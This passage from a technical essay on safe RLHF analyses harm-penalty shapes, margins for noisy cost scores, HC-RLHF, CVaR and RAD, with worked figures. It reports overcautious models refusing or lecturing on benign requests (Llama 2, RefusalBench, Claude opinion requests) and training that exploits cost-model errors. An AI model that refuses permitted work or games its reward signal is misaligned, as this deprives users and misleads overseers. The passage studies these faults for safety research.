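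None of these answers would hurt anyone, so the change is within the acceptable region. Kundu and colleagues judged that the model was at its best around step 250 and attributed the later decline to the missing helpfulness data. The evidence is only two chosen examples, and the model had become harder to provoke into harmful answers. Without a helpfulness score, the reward also did little to keep the model's answers frank.

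### Levelling off the labels

Bai and colleagues reduced over-training by limiting how extreme the probabilities in its harm labels could be. Their feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer, and the reasoning usually settled on one answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. Limiting them to between 20 and 80 per cent improved the results slightly. Limiting them to between 40 and 60 per cent improved the results further, and the team adopted that range. They judged these improvements by reading answers and published no measurements of them.

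The reason lies in how a preference model learns from a label. Suppose the label gives a probability p that answer A is better than answer B, and g is A's score minus B's. Training minimises

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))

and so pushes the scores apart with strength p − σ(g). The push stops when σ(g) equals p, at a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). If the scores end up further apart than that, training pulls them back together.

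| Label for the preferred answer | Gap at which the push stops | Effect on the odds, with a KL weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never | No limit |
| 99% | 4.6 | × 99 |
| 80% | 1.4 | × 4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | × 1.5 |

A label of 100 per cent keeps pushing the scores apart, as in Dai and colleagues' cost model. Clamping the label at 60 per cent limits how much the language model can gain by replacing a polite answer with an effusively caring one. This is a form of levelling off that applies to the labels instead of the penalty.

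The narrower range may have helped more because the feedback model was overconfident, and a second attempt at reasoning about the same pair might have favoured the other answer. It may also have helped by giving harm less weight. The same preference model learned from human labels for helpfulness, which the clamp did not change, so clamping made differences in harm count for less relative to differences in helpfulness, much as a smaller λ would. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

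Clamping also weakens the pressure against clearly harmful answers, where a developer would want it most. The target gap between bomb instructions and a refusal is at most 0.4 points, and the same limit applies between two harmless answers. A rectified penalty would remove only the gap between the harmless answers. Even so, crowdworkers judged the assistants trained with AI labels more harmless than those trained with human labels.

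### False refusals in Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues measured how refusals changed as they added safety data. They trained six versions of Llama 2 on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding different shares of about 100,000 safety examples, from none to all. They then used a classifier to detect refusals of legitimate requests. On 210 borderline prompts, which contain alarming words but are harmless, the false-refusal rate rose from 15 to 27 per cent. On Meta's ordinary helpfulness prompts, it rose from 0.006 to 0.05 per cent, or from one answer to eight.

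The problem was concentrated in a small class of prompts. The average helpfulness score barely changed, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the problem.

Meta also published answers to individual prompts, with the 0-to-1 scores its safety and helpfulness models gave them. In one prompt, the user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. In another, the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice.

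| Share of safety data used | Dessert: safety | Dessert: helpfulness | Pizza: safety | Pizza: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The dessert answers went from a wrong guess about a Thai dish to a warning against sexual activity with a pan, while the safety score rose almost throughout. On the logit scale that Meta used for rewards, the rise from 0.53 to 0.92 adds 2.3 points. A penalty that levelled off once the safety score passed 0.5 or so would give almost no reward for that rise, so this is a good example of what levelling off is meant to prevent.

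The pizza answers show a problem that levelling off the penalty would not solve. The last version refused to play along and objected to the prompt calling pineapple an "abomination". Its safety score was 0.70, lower than the 0.74 for the cheerful answer from the version with a quarter of the safety data. A penalty of any shape based on this score would have favoured the cheerful answer. The habit of refusing probably spread from other prompts. Meta's recipe for the six versions also follows its procedure for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so a harm penalty may have played no part in these results.

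Meta also saw hedging when it tried context distillation. Researchers put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of a prompt, had the model answer, and then trained it to give that answer without the instruction. Bad answers became much safer, but answers that were already good sometimes became vaguer. One user asked whether an elephant represents the Republican Party because its members are fat and lazy. The original answer explained that the symbol came from the cartoonist Thomas Nast, while the answer after distillation lectured the user about stereotypes.

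Meta therefore kept a distilled answer only if it had a better safety score than the original. This limited the damage, but a much vaguer answer could still replace the original if its safety score was slightly better. Applying the method only to answers that were originally unsafe would have been closer to a rectified penalty.

### Do newer models still over-refuse?

Recent models do well on the older tests of over-refusal. The best known are XSTest, which has 450 prompts, and OR-Bench, a much larger collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the classic tests leave little room for models to improve. On the harder part of OR-Bench, a separate classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, and the model itself refused 6.2 per cent. A user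 would see both as refusals, but changing the harm penalty in training would affect only the model's own refusals.

How often models refuse depends heavily on the subject. In *HealMed*, which asked open-ended medical questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 2 of 3,600 answers (0.06 per cent) and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. The older GPT-4o refused in 0.44 per cent, mostly in Swahili and Zulu. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models with safe-completions, but these figures don't show a benefit from it, because the earlier o4-mini refused only once.

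*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign requests 91.7 per cent of the time, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 hardly ever refused, whether the prompt was benign or not. The figure for benign requests comes from only 12 prompts, each tried five times. Refusal rates also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the prompts. One framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's overall rate from 0.6 to 86.7 per cent. Near-total refusal in a single dangerous field looks more like a deliberate policy than a side effect of rewarding ever lower harm scores.

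Newer models can also refuse requests of kinds that the classic tests don't cover. One test, from the same source as the Claude Opus 5 figures, used 60 requests for a one-line opinion, such as which major airline has the worst safety culture. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 96 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 79 per cent. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that Claude Opus 5 tended to decline. Some people would also say that a model should not accuse a named company on a hunch.

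### Why do a model's answers sound alike?

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared the base version of Llama 2 with Meta's chat version. The chat model's 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was" fell into tight clusters, and it tended to return to its usual answer even after Mohammadi had steered it elsewhere. Its choice of the next word was also more predictable. Meta trained the chat model for helpfulness as well as safety, so the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

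The developers of the open model Olmo 3 released a copy after every training stage, so Karouzos and colleagues could study each stage separately. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
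|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss. The loss was greatest in the Think version, which learned from example answers by only two other models. The reinforcement learning rewarded checkable results, such as correct mathematics, so the large losses occurred without a harm penalty in the reward.

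Some of the lost variety consisted of the base model's many different mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the drop remained on a set of short programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. An AI judge rated the trained models' stories better than the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, even though the trained models' plots and ideas varied less.

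Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness further back, to the base model. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on about 1,000 examples, including a single metaphor that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the model chose a river in 48 cases out of 100 and did not adopt the sandwich. Adding one example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor even more common. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens existing preferences but doesn't introduce new ones. That is slightly too strong, since the model did adopt the unusual metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times.

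Other research attributes the loss of variety to other causes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one model's training data, so some stock material evidently comes straight from the training examples.

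The KL penalty is another possible cause of lost variety. If two answers have equal scores, training with this penalty keeps their relative odds the same as in the starting model, so any existing preference remains. If the scores differ slightly and the penalty's weight (β) is low, training turns that small gap into a large change in the odds. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.3 points multiplies the odds by about 20. Karouzos and colleagues cite theoretical work that attributes lost variety to this mechanism. But it can't explain the largest losses in Olmo 3, because they came during supervised fine-tuning, and the later reinforcement learning had no KL penalty.

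Raters may also prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that people favour answers to which base models assign high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted these preferences perfectly would have the same bias. Suppose the starting model gives two equally good answers 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and the bias adds the logarithm of each answer's probability to its score. Training with a KL weight of 1 then moves the split to 94 and 6 per cent.

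This bias is the most plausible way for a harm score to reduce variety. When people have to choose the less harmful of two safe answers, they may well pick the more conventional one. The cost model would then learn to score conventional wording as less harmful, and a linear penalty would reward that wording in every answer. A rectified penalty would remove this pressure from acceptable answers, but the same bias would remain in the helpfulness score. In the DARLING experiments, a quality score alone was enough to remove most of a model's variety. A rectified penalty would therefore probably do more to prevent refusals and stock advice than to restore variety.

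### How to test the slope itself

To show that pressure inside the acceptable region causes these faults, researchers would have to change that pressure and nothing else. They could train several models with the penalty

P(C) = λ max(C, 0) + μ min(C, 0)

where λ is the slope above the limit and μ the slope below it. Setting μ = 0 gives the rectified penalty, and μ = λ gives the linear one. In the worked example about cleaning products, with λ fixed at 3, the frank answer scores highest until μ reaches 7/11, and the refusal scores highest after that. The penalty for the unsafe answer is the same in every run.

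The models being compared would need the same starting point, prompts, reward model and cost model. The weight λ would have to stay constant, because a Lagrange multiplier would adjust to the new slope and also change the pressure on harmful answers. An algorithm that divides by the group's standard deviation would rescale the differences in reward, making the runs harder to compare. A steeper slope may also move a model further from its starting point, so researchers should compare the runs at equal KL divergence as well as after equal training.

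People and AI judges with no role in the training would then score the answers for harm and for each of the four faults. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a false-refusal rate of 5 per cent from one of 8 per cent takes about 1,000 harmless prompts per model. Estimating each slope also takes several training runs, because results vary by chance.

If refusals and hedging increased with μ while the judges found no reduction in harm, the slope would be the cause. If they were just as common at μ = 0, something else would be the cause, perhaps earlier training or refusals that spread from harmful prompts. A further run could shuffle the harm scores among the safe answers to each prompt. Any damage in that run would come from random noise. Damage only in the unshuffled runs would suggest that the cause is something the cost model consistently gives lower harm scores, such as refusals.

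Two published experiments come close to answering this question. Wang and colleagues compared raw and levelled-off harmlessness scores. Their results are the best evidence that the shape of the reward affects the use of stock phrases, but they had no helpfulness score and no limit on acceptable harm. Peng and colleagues included both when they compared RePO with Safe RLHF, but they changed more than the slope of the harm penalty and did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

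## Where should the cut-off lie when the score is uncertain?

The cut-off should normally lie below the limit of acceptable harm, by a margin that grows with the noise in the harm score and with how serious it would be to let a harmful output through. A small penalty should remain below the cut-off only if the developer cares about differences in harm among acceptable outputs. In that case, a gentle slope makes better use of a noisy score than a hard stop does, as long as the errors are random.

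Testing laboratories face a similar problem when they decide whether a product meets a specification, and their guidance supplies much of the reasoning.

### How wide should the margin be?

Suppose again that a harm score is an output's true harm plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. An output whose true harm is exactly at the limit of 0 scores below 0 half of the time, so a cut-off at 0 passes half of these outputs. To pass only 5 per cent of them, the developer needs a cut-off 1.645 standard deviations lower, at −1.645 × 0.6, or about −0.99.

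| True harm | Passes with a cut-off at 0 | Passes with a cut-off at −0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.96% | 95% |
| −1 | 95% | 51% |
| −0.5 | 80% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| +0.5 | 20% | 0.7% |
| +1 | 5% | 0.05% |

The margin blocks nearly all the harmful outputs, but it also blocks many acceptable ones. JCGM (2012), the joint committee responsible for the international guides on measurement, points out that moving a cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

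UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance for British testing laboratories, gives the same multiplier of 1.645 for a 5 per cent risk. But UKAS defines the risk as the probability that an item with a given reading is over the limit, while the calculation above gives the probability that an item at the limit passes. These probabilities match only if the laboratory knew little about the item before measuring it.

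A developer often knows something beforehand about how harmful a model's outputs are. Suppose their true harm averages −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that practically none are harmful. A cut-off at −0.99 rejects about 49 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent for a cut-off at 0, without making the model safer. JCGM similarly notes that if a factory rarely makes items near the limit, it has few chances to misjudge one.

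The risk of accepting an unsafe answer at a given cut-off depends on the outputs being scored. Experts judged 9.2 per cent of the Safe RLHF answers that Pandit and colleagues' cost model accepted to be unsafe, compared with 6.2 per cent of the accepted CS-RLHF answers.

UKAS also describes rules with a third outcome, "retest", for readings near the limit. A developer could send outputs that score between −0.99 and +0.99 to a person or to a separately trained cost model. Doing this for every such output during training would be expensive, but it could work for choosing training examples or checking a finished model.

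### When one mistake is worse than the other

The 5 per cent figure is only a convention. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general rule, which is to make the decision with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a harmful output is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, and an output has a probability p of being harmful. Accepting it has an expected loss of 9p, and refusing it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The developer should therefore accept it only if 9p is less than 1 − p, which means p is below 0.1.

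If a harmful output is k times as bad as a needless refusal, the highest acceptable probability of harm is 1/(1 + k). The table gives the corresponding score cut-off for a noise level of 0.6, assuming the developer knew little about the output before seeing its score.

| Cost of a harmful output, relative to a needless refusal | Accept if the probability of harm is below | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
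| 1/3 | 75% | +0.40 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | −0.77 |
| 19 | 5% | −0.99 |
| 99 | 1% | −1.40 |
| 999 | 0.1% | −1.85 |

A cut-off exactly at the limit is therefore right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. The last rows depend heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, because they concern rare, large errors. A cost model that occasionally scores a dangerous answer several points too low would need a much wider margin.

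The rule also justifies different cut-offs for different types of harm. A developer might treat mild rudeness as less serious than a needless refusal, and so accept some outputs that score slightly above the limit. JCGM gives an example of police allowing a similar margin above a speed limit. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a relative uncertainty of 2 per cent, officers who want to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

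Noise can also differ between types of harm. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 for insults and 1.5 for medical advice, keeping the risk at 5 per cent would require margins of 0.99 and 2.47 respectively. One cut-off for both would be too strict for insults or too lenient for medical advice. Setting separate cut-offs requires knowing which type of harm an output might involve, which a single harm score doesn't show.

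### The penalty that expected harm implies

A cut-off alone doesn't account for how harmful an output is. If the developer gives each unit of true harm T a weight of λ, the ideal penalty is λT, but the developer sees only the score C. The best substitute is λE[T | C], λ times the average true harm of outputs with that score. It has the smallest mean squared error of any function of the score, and its average over all outputs equals that of λT.

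If true harm has an average of m, and both true harm and the errors are normally distributed, then

E[T | C] = m + ρ(C − m)

where ρ is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. The penalty's slope is therefore λρ. In the earlier example, ρ was 0.1 among acceptable outputs and 0.92 in a group that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so the best slope is about a tenth of λ in one case and nearly the whole of λ in the other.

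A single normal distribution always gives a straight line, but a mixture gives a curve. Suppose half of a model's outputs are acceptable, with an average true harm of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The other half are mostly harmful, with an average of +2 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise is still 0.6.

| Harm score | Expected true harm |
|---|---|
| −4 | −2.20 |
| −3 | −2.10 |
| −2 | −2.00 |
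| −1 | −1.79 |
| 0 | +0.41 |
| +1 | +1.26 |
| +2 | +2.00 |
| +3 | +2.74 |

Lowering the score by one point lowers expected harm by only 0.1 between −4 and −2, but by 2.2 between 0 and −1, because scores in that range help to show which half an output came from. With normal errors, the slope at any score equals λ times the variance of true harm among outputs with that score, divided by the variance of the noise. The slope is zero only if all those outputs are equally harmful.

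The calculation therefore supports a gentle slope over a hard stop. In the cleaning-products example, a λ of 3 and a reliability ratio of 0.1 would give a slope of 0.3 among the acceptable answers. The refusal scores higher than the frank answer only when the slope exceeds 7/11, so training would still favour the frank answer.

The argument assumes that harm below the limit matters. If it does not, the developer should use λE[max(T, 0) | C] instead. When the developer knows little beforehand, the slope of this penalty is λ times the probability that the output is over the limit. With noise of 0.6, the slope is half of λ at a score of 0, 5 per cent of λ at −0.99 and less than a thousandth of λ at −2. This is a rectified penalty with a rounded corner, and a hard cut-off at about −1 approximates it.

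### How training undermines the calculation

Both penalties are based on a fixed population of outputs, but training changes that population. As a model becomes safer, its outputs vary less in true harm, so the reliability ratio falls. If the standard deviation of true harm falls from 2 to 0.2, the best slope falls from 0.92λ to 0.1λ. A developer who kept the original slope would then have a penalty about nine times too steep.

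Training also favours outputs that the cost model scores too low. Suppose outputs scoring −10 were harmless before training. After training, many outputs with that score may contain a phrase that wrongly lowers it, so their expected harm is higher. The developer would have to collect new human labels and estimate the curve again after each round of training.

A gentle slope below the cut-off would keep rewarding such a phrase, and GRPO's rescaling can magnify that slope. Both are good reasons to prefer a hard stop, even if small differences in harm matter.

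### HC-RLHF: a margin on the average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin to the average harm score instead of to each output's score. Their method, HC-RLHF, guards against the possibility that a model looks safe only because of the particular prompts in the sample. It has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on harmlessness comparisons.
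2. Divide the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set, which had 4,000 prompts in the main experiments.
3. Train the language model for helpfulness, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a deliberately pessimistic constraint: the average harm score plus K times its standard deviation must not exceed a threshold.
4. Have the trained model answer the held-out prompts, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average harm score.
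5. Return the model if the bound is within the threshold. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the developer can go back to an earlier model.

The bound in step 4 is the sample average plus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores, n is the number of answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The experiments allowed a 10 per cent chance of error, which makes t about 1.28. If s is 5 and n is 4,000, the bound is only 0.1 points above the average.

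The margin is much wider in training because it has to allow for small batches and for repeated adjustment of the model to the same prompts. With 128 answers in a batch, the published formula gives a K of about 0.5. If the standard deviation is again 5, the average must be about 2.5 points below the threshold.

The standard deviation in the constraint also changes the shape of the penalty. Differentiating the reward formula in the paper gives a slope of

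λ(1 + K(C − average)/s)

With K = 0.5, the penalty's slope is 1.5λ for an output one standard deviation above the average harm score, 0.5λ for one that far below it, and zero at two standard deviations below. Past that point, lowering the harm score further reduces the reward. HC-RLHF therefore gives the strongest incentive to reduce harm in the worst outputs, but the score at which this incentive stops moves with the model's average and has no fixed relation to an acceptable level of harm.

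Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 100 test prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With Llama 3.2-3B, HC-RLHF won 55 per cent of the comparisons on helpfulness and lost 30 per cent, and won 46 per cent on harmlessness and lost 29 per cent. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar. HC-RLHF also used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from the original Safe RLHF, so the margin may not explain all of the improvement.

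To test the guarantee, the method was run 30 times on a smaller model, with 1,000 training prompts each time. No run returned a model whose average was over the threshold. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4 per cent of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every model passed the held-out test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch one over the threshold.

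Another experiment tested thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one training run at each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The guarantee covers only the cost model's average score, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. It also assumes that users' prompts resemble the held-out prompts, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. Using more prompts reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct errors in the cost model. If that model scored every answer three points too low, an unsafe language model could pass the test with high confidence.

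The threshold's meaning is also uncertain, because this cost model learns only from comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues left out the label terms that Safe RLHF uses to set zero at the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Applying the same held-out test to the share of answers that people judge harmful would avoid both this problem and the offsetting. If people judged 1 per cent of 4,000 answers harmful, the upper bound would be about 1.2 per cent.

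### Calibrating the score

To accept only outputs with less than a 10 per cent chance of harm, a developer has to know which score corresponds to 10 per cent. This requires a calibrated score, meaning one that converts to a probability matching how often outputs with that score are harmful. On their own, the label terms in Safe RLHF would train σ(C) to estimate the probability of a harmful label, which would put the 10 per cent point at C = −2.2. But the comparison term pushes scores further apart, so this conversion may be wrong.

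The developer can check whether the scores are calibrated by having people label a sample of the current model's outputs, then fitting a curve such as σ(a + bC) to the labels, where C is the score. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, the scores are twice as spread out as they should be, and an output with a score of −4.4 has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. The labelled outputs should mainly be ones near the likely cut-off. With 400 labels, the developer can estimate a harm rate of 10 per cent to within about 3 percentage points.

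An overall error rate is a poor substitute for an estimate of each output's risk. The 9.2 per cent for Safe RLHF, for example, was an average over all the accepted answers. The risk was probably higher for answers just inside the cut-off, so a rule that accepts only outputs with less than a 10 per cent risk would have needed a stricter cut-off.

Errors in the human labels limit how accurately the score can be calibrated. In the BeaverTails data, two annotators disagreed about safety 18 per cent of the time. If they made errors independently and at the same rate, each mislabelled about 10 per cent of outputs. Single labels would then mark about 10 per cent of safe outputs as harmful, so the developer could not use them to find the point where the true risk is 10 per cent. Taking the majority of five labels would reduce the error rate to about 1 per cent, provided that the errors were independent.

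### When the zero point moves

Developers often retrain the cost model as the language model changes, which may shift the zero point of its scores. This shift affects a rectified penalty but not a linear penalty with a fixed weight. If a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight, the shift changes that weight.

The effect on a multiplier can be very large. In their later paper on choosing among finished answers, Chittepu and colleagues varied the limit on the average harm score for Llama 3.2-3B and chose the best of 20 answers to each prompt.

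| Limit on the average | Penalty weight λ | Average achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | No solution | – |

Tightening the limit from −3.5 to −4.5 multiplied the penalty's weight by more than 250 and lowered the average score by less than one point. If a retrained cost model scored every answer one point higher, keeping the limit at −3.5 would have the same effect as tightening it.

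The main experiments used a limit of −4 for Llama and +0.8 for Qwen because the two starting models had different average scores. This made both problems solvable, but it based each limit on what the starting model could achieve instead of on an agreed level of harm.

After each retraining, a developer could reset the cut-off using a fixed set of outputs that several people have labelled. The new cost model would score this set, and the developer would move the cut-off to the score where the share of harmful outputs equals the chosen risk. If the old cut-off was −1 and the new model scores every output two points higher, the new cut-off is +1. If the spread of scores has also changed, the developer has to refit the whole curve and adjust the penalty weight, because one point no longer represents the same amount of harm.

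The reference set also needs new examples as the language model changes. A cost model could score all the old outputs correctly and still incorrectly score a style of answer that first appeared in the latest round of training.

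## When should pressure on harm continue?

Pressure on harm should continue for any output above the limit, however bad it is. Below the limit, it should continue only where a lower harm score reflects a real reduction in harm, large enough to justify any loss of helpfulness. There are serious arguments for pushing further than that, mostly because the outputs users get will differ from the ones developers scored in training.

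### Models that settle beside the limit

A more specific answer to a risky question is often both more helpful and more harmful. If the penalty stops at the limit, training for helpfulness can move answers up to the limit and leave them there. A constraint on average harm has the same weakness, since the best model's average is at the limit whenever the constraint's multiplier is positive. Neither method leaves a margin for prompts that raise harm scores, which attackers search for.

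Suppose answers with harm scores above zero count as harmful, and a model's scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, so that about 2 per cent of its answers are harmful. A new kind of prompt that raises every score by two points would make half of them harmful. If training had pushed the average down to −5, the same prompt would make only about 0.1 per cent harmful. Chittepu and colleagues similarly warn that, in their method for choosing among finished answers, a penalty weight fitted to one set of prompts may not suit the prompts users send.

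The best reply is that a safety margin gives the same protection. If the cut-off were at −3 and the model settled near it in the same way, its scores would also average −5, and the penalty could then stop. A linear penalty would keep lowering the scores, but some of that further reduction may add no protection. For example, training can lower the average by turning frank answers about cleaning products into refusals, which does nothing to stop an attacker who disguises a request for a poison. Training on the attacks themselves, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds, is more direct. The harmful answers to those prompts score above the cut-off, so a rectified penalty applies to them in full.

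Models also don't always settle beside the limit. RePO's safe answers ended up far below it without any reward for going there.

### Small harms and many users

A limit on the harm penalty applies to one answer at a time, but a risk that is negligible in one answer may matter across a billion. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of contributing to an injury. No rater would mark any of them as harmful, yet together they would contribute to 100 injuries a day. A slightly more careful style that halved the risk would prevent 50 of those injuries, but a penalty that levels off would not encourage it.

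But the number of users multiplies the benefits as well as the harms. Suppose the same answers also prevent an injury one time in five million, or 200 times a day, because they state plainly what is dangerous. If the more careful style made the warnings half as effective, it would prevent 50 injuries and allow 100 others. Doubling the number of users doubles both figures, so it doesn't change which style is better.

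The argument is stronger for harms that add up across many answers. A slight political slant in one answer is trivial, but the same slant in much of what an electorate reads might not be. A cost model that rates answers one at a time would miss this cumulative harm, and pushing its score lower wouldn't necessarily reduce the slant. The developer would have to measure the slant across many answers and set a separate target for it.

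Where a cost model does measure small harms reliably, the gentle slope described earlier is the right response.

### Safety that later training erodes

Developers often continue training a model after its harm training, for example on programming or tool use, which could reduce its caution. A linear penalty counteracts this loss from the first step, whereas a rectified penalty has no effect until an answer crosses the limit, by which time the model may have lost most of its safety margin.

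In practice, the pressure returns gradually as the average harm score rises, because individual answers vary. Averaged over a model's answers, the slope of a rectified penalty is λ times the share of answers above the limit. If harm scores have a standard deviation of 2, that share is 0.13 per cent when the average is −6, 2.3 per cent at −4 and 16 per cent at −2. The pressure at −4 is weak, but nearly 98 per cent of answers are still acceptable, and the full penalty applies to each of the others.

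A Lagrange multiplier can respond much more slowly than a rectified penalty with a fixed weight, which needs no time to recover. Under Safe RLHF's update rule, a multiplier that has shrunk close to zero grows back slowly.

A more serious danger is that later training removes a safeguard whose loss shows only on rare, hostile prompts. If the later training doesn't include those prompts, no answer crosses the limit and the rectified penalty stays at zero. A linear penalty would still apply pressure, but only to answers to ordinary prompts, which may not restore the safeguard. With either penalty, the developer has to keep hostile prompts in the training mix. If the later stage has no harm penalty, the shape of the penalty used in the earlier stage makes no difference.

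### Capping the penalty for severe harm

Letting the penalty level off at the harmful end is a separate and more dangerous choice. A sigmoid penalty with a height of 10 subtracts 9.93 points from an output with a harm score of 5 and 10.00 points from one with a score of 50. The second output is far worse, but scoring a tenth of a point higher on helpfulness would more than offset its larger penalty.

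Suppose a model could give two harmful answers to a request for a poison. The vague answer scores 6 for helpfulness and 5 for harm, and the detailed one scores 7 for helpfulness and 50 for harm.

| Penalty | Total for the vague answer | Total for the detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, 10σ(C) | −3.93 | −3.00 |
| Rectified, 2 max(C, 0) | −4.00 | −93.00 |
| Logarithmic, 5 ln(1 + max(C, 0)) | −2.96 | −12.66 |

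With a KL weight of 1, training with the bounded penalty multiplies the odds of the detailed answer over the vague one by about 2.5. A refusal with a helpfulness score of 1 would still score higher than both. The cap therefore does the most harm when a model rarely produces a safe answer to a prompt, so that training mainly shifts probability among harmful ones. It also fails if a harmful answer is more than 10 points more helpful than the best safe one, because the harmful answer then scores higher no matter how dangerous it is.

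The slope is also a problem because it is about 0.07 at a harm score of 5 but practically zero at 50. A model whose answers all scored around 50 would therefore get almost no reward for making them less harmful.

Developers have reason to limit large penalties because one mistaken score of 500 could dominate a training update, and very large rewards can destabilize PPO's critic. The logarithmic penalty in the table is a compromise. It stays at zero for acceptable outputs, then grows slowly and without a cap as harm increases.

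OpenAI's safe-completion reward is also flat at the harmful end. Every severe violation earns zero, however helpful the output is, so the reward doesn't discourage the worst violations more than other severe ones.

### Aiming at the worst outputs

If the main concern is rare, severe harm, a developer can penalize only the most harmful outputs instead of every output. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages only the worst outcomes. At a level of 0.9, it is the average harm score of the most harmful tenth of outputs.

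Suppose 95 of a model's 100 answers are safe and score −10, while five are harmful and score +20. The overall average is −8.5, well within a limit of 0, but the worst ten answers average +5, so the model would fail a CVaR limit of 0. Safe answers can still offset harmful ones within the worst tenth. If only three answers scored +20, the worst ten would average −1 and the model would pass. Rectifying the scores, by replacing negative ones with zero before averaging, would prevent this by raising that average to +6.

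A CVaR constraint also levels off. With a multiplier of λ, the slope is 10λ for the worst tenth of outputs and zero for the rest. But the dividing line depends on the model's outputs, so the constraint can keep putting pressure on acceptable outputs if the developer sets a strict enough limit.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) includes CVaR in a more general method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD compares all the harm scores of the model in training with those of its starting model. If each model's outputs are sorted from least to most harmful, and the model in training scores no higher than the starting model at any rank, its outputs are safer in a strong sense that statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance.

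Full dominance is hard to train for, so RAD uses a looser requirement:

∫ w(q) max(Q_start(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the harm score that a share q of a model's outputs fall at or below, and w(q) is the weight on that rank. The left-hand side is the weighted average improvement across ranks, which must be at least κ. Equal weights make this similar to a constraint on the average harm score. CVaR weights count only the worst tenth of outputs. With the setting used in the experiments, exponential weights count the most harmful output about 20 times as heavily as the least harmful.

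The formula counts improvements and ignores ranks that get worse. With equal weights and κ set to 10, a model could lower nine tenths of its scores by 12 points, raise the worst tenth by 50 points, and still meet the requirement, because 0.9 × 12 is 10.8, which is more than 10. Chittepu and colleagues report that such reversals typically shrink towards zero by the end of training, but the constraint doesn't rule them out. Weights that emphasize the worst outputs reduce this concern.

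They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each set of weights and compared the results with Safe RLHF. The starting model's average harm score was about 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 to match RAD's κ of 10. They used the cost model from training to classify answers as safe or unsafe. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' answers to hostile prompts from HarmBench, which were not used in training. The last two columns show how often it rated each model less or more harmful than Safe RLHF; the rest were ties.

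| Training | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
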